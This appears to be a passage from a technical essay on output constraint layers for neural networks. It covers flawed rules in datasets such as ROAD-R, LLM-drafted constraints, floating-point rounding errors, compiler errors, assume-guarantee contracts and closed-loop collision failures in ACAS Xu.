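Stoian and Giunchiglia wrote rules by hand for the house prices and a dataset on cervical cancer, and kept those that every example satisfied. ROAD-R's rules went through the same test, which can reject true rules and accept false ones.

Checking rules against the labels rejects a true rule when mistaken labels break it. For ROAD-R, Giunchiglia and colleagues dropped the rule that nothing can move towards the car and away from it at once, because annotators had mislabelled some boxes. A layer built on the remaining rules can therefore predict that a vehicle is doing both. The 2023 manifesto recommends correcting the labels instead, which is better when the rule is true by definition, as it is here. It also suggests showing annotators only the label combinations that the rules allow. This would speed up their work, but it would also stop them from recording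 exceptions to a false rule.

The test accepts a false rule when the exceptions are too rare to appear in the data. If a rule holds in *n* independent examples, the share of exceptions is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The cervical cancer dataset has roughly 1,200 patients, so a rule that all of them satisfy could still be false for one patient in 400. For an "if … then" rule, only the examples that satisfy the "if" part count towards *n*. ROAD-R has many more than 1,200 boxes, but they come from successive frames of 22 videos, so they are far from independent.

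### When the correct answer is forbidden

One of ROAD-R's clauses is "not red, or not amber". The videos come from Oxford, and British traffic lights show red and amber together just before they turn green. The annotations satisfy the clause in every box, so the annotators presumably gave this phase a single colour.

Suppose a network recognises the phase and gives red a probability of 0.95 and amber 0.9, independently of each other. The correct combination then has a raw probability of 0.855. The semantic probabilistic layer (SPL) sets this to zero and scales up the rest:

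| Colours | Raw probability | After the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Red and amber | 0.855 | 0 |
| Red only | 0.095 | 0.66 |
| Amber only | 0.045 | 0.31 |
| Neither | 0.005 | 0.03 |

The layer predicts red alone. More training can't fix this, because no setting of the weights makes the layer return the correct answer. Other layers that enforce the clause have the same problem, whichever colour they keep. The mistake is fairly harmless here, since the car should stay still in either case, but software that prepares to move off on red and amber would never receive that signal.

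The clause that a cyclist cannot brake may be true of the "brake" label as the annotators used it, although it looks just as false. ROAD-R's description of the label mentions both slowing down and lit brake lights, which bicycles normally lack. A programmer who sees only the label's name could still conclude that a cyclist who isn't "braking" isn't slowing down.

### Contradictions that a solver misses

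Stoian and Giunchiglia's compiler flags rules that no output can satisfy, but it can't detect when two rules reflect different intentions. In ROAD-R, the explanation of one clause lists cyclists among the agents that can brake, while another clause excludes them. Any prediction without the "brake" label satisfies both clauses, so a solver finds no contradiction.

A more useful check uses the solver to test, for each label and each pair of labels, whether any compliant prediction contains it. ROAD-R's 41 labels form only 820 pairs. Someone who knows the roads can then read the list of pairs that the requirements rule out and look for any that occur in practice.

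### Learning and drafting rules automatically

Programs can also learn rules from examples, a task called constraint acquisition. This makes the difficulty with rare cases worse, because the data are the only reason for the rule. Suppose emergency vehicles appear in 0.1% of boxes and bus stops in 1%, independently. Among 100,000 independent boxes, one on average will contain both, but there is about a 37% chance that none will. If none do, a program that forbids every pair it has never seen would conclude that an ambulance can't be at a bus stop. Some methods avoid this by also learning from invalid examples or by asking an expert about doubtful combinations.

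Language models can draft rules from a written description instead. Bortolotti and colleagues tested this with open-weight models on 18 tasks, giving the models every variable's name and meaning. With a detailed description and its best settings, gpt-oss-120b produced a usable formula for all 18 tasks, and 16 of the formulas allowed exactly the same outputs as the experts' versions. Two smaller models failed on six and seven tasks, respectively.

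The formula for ROAD-R was one of the two that didn't match. It allowed about 3% more label combinations than the hand-written rules, and the network trained with it had an F1 score of 0.22 instead of 0.31. The mismatch may not have caused the drop, because the score fell by the same amount on another task with an exactly equivalent formula. The smallest of the three models produced a clearer failure. Its formula for one task allowed only 2% of the valid outputs, so SPL could never predict the other 98%.

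Vague descriptions made the drafts considerably worse, so the method still needs someone who can state the requirement precisely. The benchmark also treats the experts' rules as correct, so a model that reproduced ROAD-R's rules perfectly would also reproduce any errors in them, including any in the rule about red and amber.

### Rounded numbers

Computers usually run neural networks with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have about seven significant digits, and round after each operation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) explains that the resulting errors are large enough to invalidate many of the safety proofs that verifiers produce. The errors also depend on the order of operations. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that parallel hardware can change this order from run to run, so the deployed network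 is a different mathematical object from the one that verifiers analyse.

A constraint layer avoids most problems with rounding. Its proof covers every raw output, even one changed by rounding, so only the arithmetic in the layer itself matters. The hierarchy layer does almost no arithmetic. It takes maximums, which need no rounding because a maximum is always one of its inputs. The program must still reject raw outputs that aren't numbers, which can occur after an overflow.

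Rounding can, however, cause errors in CCN, the layer for rules with several conditions. CCN scores "not upper abdomen" as 1 minus the score of "upper abdomen", and a label is on if its score exceeds 0.5. The largest 32-bit number below 0.5 is about 0.49999997. If "upper abdomen" has this score, it is off, so its negation should pass the threshold. But 1 − 0.49999997 lies exactly halfway between 0.5 and the next 32-bit number, and the standard rounding rule gives 0.5, so the negation doesn't pass either.

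Suppose "abdomen" scores 0.6, "upper abdomen" exactly 0.5 and "lower abdomen" 0.3. The rule "abdomen, not upper abdomen → lower abdomen" then raises "lower abdomen" only to 0.5, which is too low to switch the label on, so the layer predicts an abdomen with no parts. Scores of exactly 0.5 are rare, but one will probably occur in a system that scores hundreds of millions of labels. Deciding which labels are on before applying the rules would remove the problem.

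*Casper* states its theorem for a margin that shrinks to zero. In the example of a shape that must be yellow, this margin keeps yellow just above the other colour when the layer moves both to about 0.4. A real program needs a fixed margin, which can be too small. In 32-bit arithmetic, 0.4 − 0.00000001 is still 0.4, so the two colours tie, and a program that breaks ties by taking the first value may choose the forbidden colour. Returning the value that the layer selected is safer than searching for the highest probability again.

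Rounding causes similar problems for numeric limits. Suppose three shares of a budget must add up to at most 0.6, and the layer returns 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. In 64-bit arithmetic, adding the first two shares first gives 0.6000000000000001, which breaks the limit, while adding the last two first gives 0.6. An output can therefore meet the limit when the layer adds the shares but break it when the receiving program adds them in a different order. Making the layer's limit slightly stricter than the real one solves this for inequalities, as it does for the tolerances of iterative layers. Strict limits such as "above 5" also need a margin. That margin can't be the smallest positive number the computer can store, because adding it to 5 gives 5.

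### Errors in the code

A compiler can also turn correct rules into the wrong layer. The published compilation steps for SPL's cat and dog example contain such an error. One quick test is to count the label combinations a circuit allows by setting every indicator to 1. For a circuit compiled from ROAD-R's rules, the result should match the count that a separate solver has already produced. This test only detects errors that change the count.

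Proving the code correct is a stronger remedy. Tobler and colleagues did this for a robustness certifier after finding serious errors in the published one. Constraint layers seem well suited to this, because their code is usually short and the proof doesn't involve the network's weights. A simpler protection, also suggested for approximate layers, is to check the final output and fall back to a safe default if it violates a requirement. This catches both rounding errors and compiler errors.

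### What the planner can rely on

Engineers often verify large systems one component at a time. In assume-guarantee reasoning, each component has a contract that states what it assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs if the assumptions hold. When one component's guarantee implies the next one's assumption, the two proofs combine.

For example, a car's planner, the program that decides how to drive, might add "brake" to a list of commands for a red light and "accelerate" for a green one. The programmer proves that if at most one colour is on, the list never contains both commands. The constraint layer guarantees at most one colour for every raw output of the network. Together, the proofs show that the car never receives both commands from one traffic light. Neither proof requires inspecting the network, so engineers can retrain or replace it without redoing them.

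Without a layer that guarantees the requirements, it isn't safe to assume that a network's outputs satisfy them. Giunchiglia and colleagues show a detector that labelled a traffic light red in one frame and both red and green in the next.

The planner still can't assume that the colour is right. If the network misclassifies a red light as green, the layer passes on "green", the planner sends "accelerate", and every contract still holds. The contracts therefore guarantee that the car never gets contradictory commands, but whether it stops at red lights depends on how often the network is wrong, which only testing can estimate.

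The contract also has to mean the same thing in the output layer and in the software that uses its output. ROAD-R's rules apply to one box at a time, so a detector that draws two boxes around one traffic light can label one red and the other green without breaking a rule. If it draws no box, the rules don't apply. The layer and the software also have to use the same threshold. Scores of 0.7 for red and 0.4 for green comply at a threshold of 0.5, but a planner that applies a threshold of 0.3 gets both colours. Passing on final labels instead of scores prevents this mismatch.

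Sometimes a better planner makes the assumption unnecessary. A planner that accelerates only if green is on and red is off can handle a prediction of both colours without a layer. This is easy for one rule, but with 243 rules, a layer saves the programmer from handling trillions of meaningless combinations.

### Aircraft that follow the rules and still collide

The safety rules for ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, apply to one advisory at a time. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tested whether the original networks prevent collisions over a whole encounter. The test is closed-loop because each advisory changes the aircraft's position, which affects the next advisory.

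Their model favours the system by assuming that sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows every advisory immediately, and the other aircraft, called the intruder, flies straight at a constant speed. A failure means the two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation.

Bak and Tran worked backwards from these failures. They divided them into about 1.3 million groups by position, speed and heading, and calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. They kept only the earlier positions from which the networks would have given the advisory that led to the failure, and repeated this second by second. If a chain of these positions reaches the start of an encounter, when the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, the system is unsafe. They rounded the networks' inputs to a grid to keep the number of cases finite. They then replayed each failure they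 found on the original networks without rounding.

The search usually found a real failure in less than a minute. In one, a slow aircraft begins to turn as soon as the intruder comes into range but can't get out of the way in time. In another, the aircraft is already moving out of the intruder's path when the system turns it back. A third seems to come from the way the network receives angles. The direction directly behind the aircraft can be written as either −180° or 180°. When the intruder crosses it, the input jumps from one value to the other, and the advisory changes from a weak left turn to a strong right turn seconds before the failure.

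Random testing would rarely reveal these cases. Bak and Tran found an average of 17 failures in 1.5 million simulated encounters at equal altitude. However, they proved that the version with rounded inputs is safe when the system's own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The original networks failed again at 964 feet per second.

*Differentiable Logic for Correct-by-Construction Neural Networks* (Flinkow, 2026) describes the system as "verified safe in isolation, unsafe in closed-loop setting". "Verified safe in isolation" is an overstatement, since most of the original networks broke a published rule for some input. An output layer can enforce those rules, but that wouldn't prove the aircraft safe, because none of the rules covers what happens after the network issues an advisory.

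To exclude these failures, a requirement would have to permit an advisory only if some later sequence of advisories could still keep the aircraft apart. Mell and colleagues enforced a rule of this kind on the simpler VerticalCAS, and action shields calculate their permitted actions in the same way. Such a rule would forbid turning back into the intruder's path whenever a safe alternative existed. It can't help if every advisory already leads to a failure when the intruder comes into range, because no advisory is then allowed. For the slow aircraft, Bak and Tran suggest detecting intruders from further away or adding an advisory not to turn.

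The calculation also needs a model of how the intruder flies. If the intruder is faster and tries to collide, every advisory may fail, so the guarantee has to be limited to specified kinds of intruder, such as those that fly straight at a constant speed.
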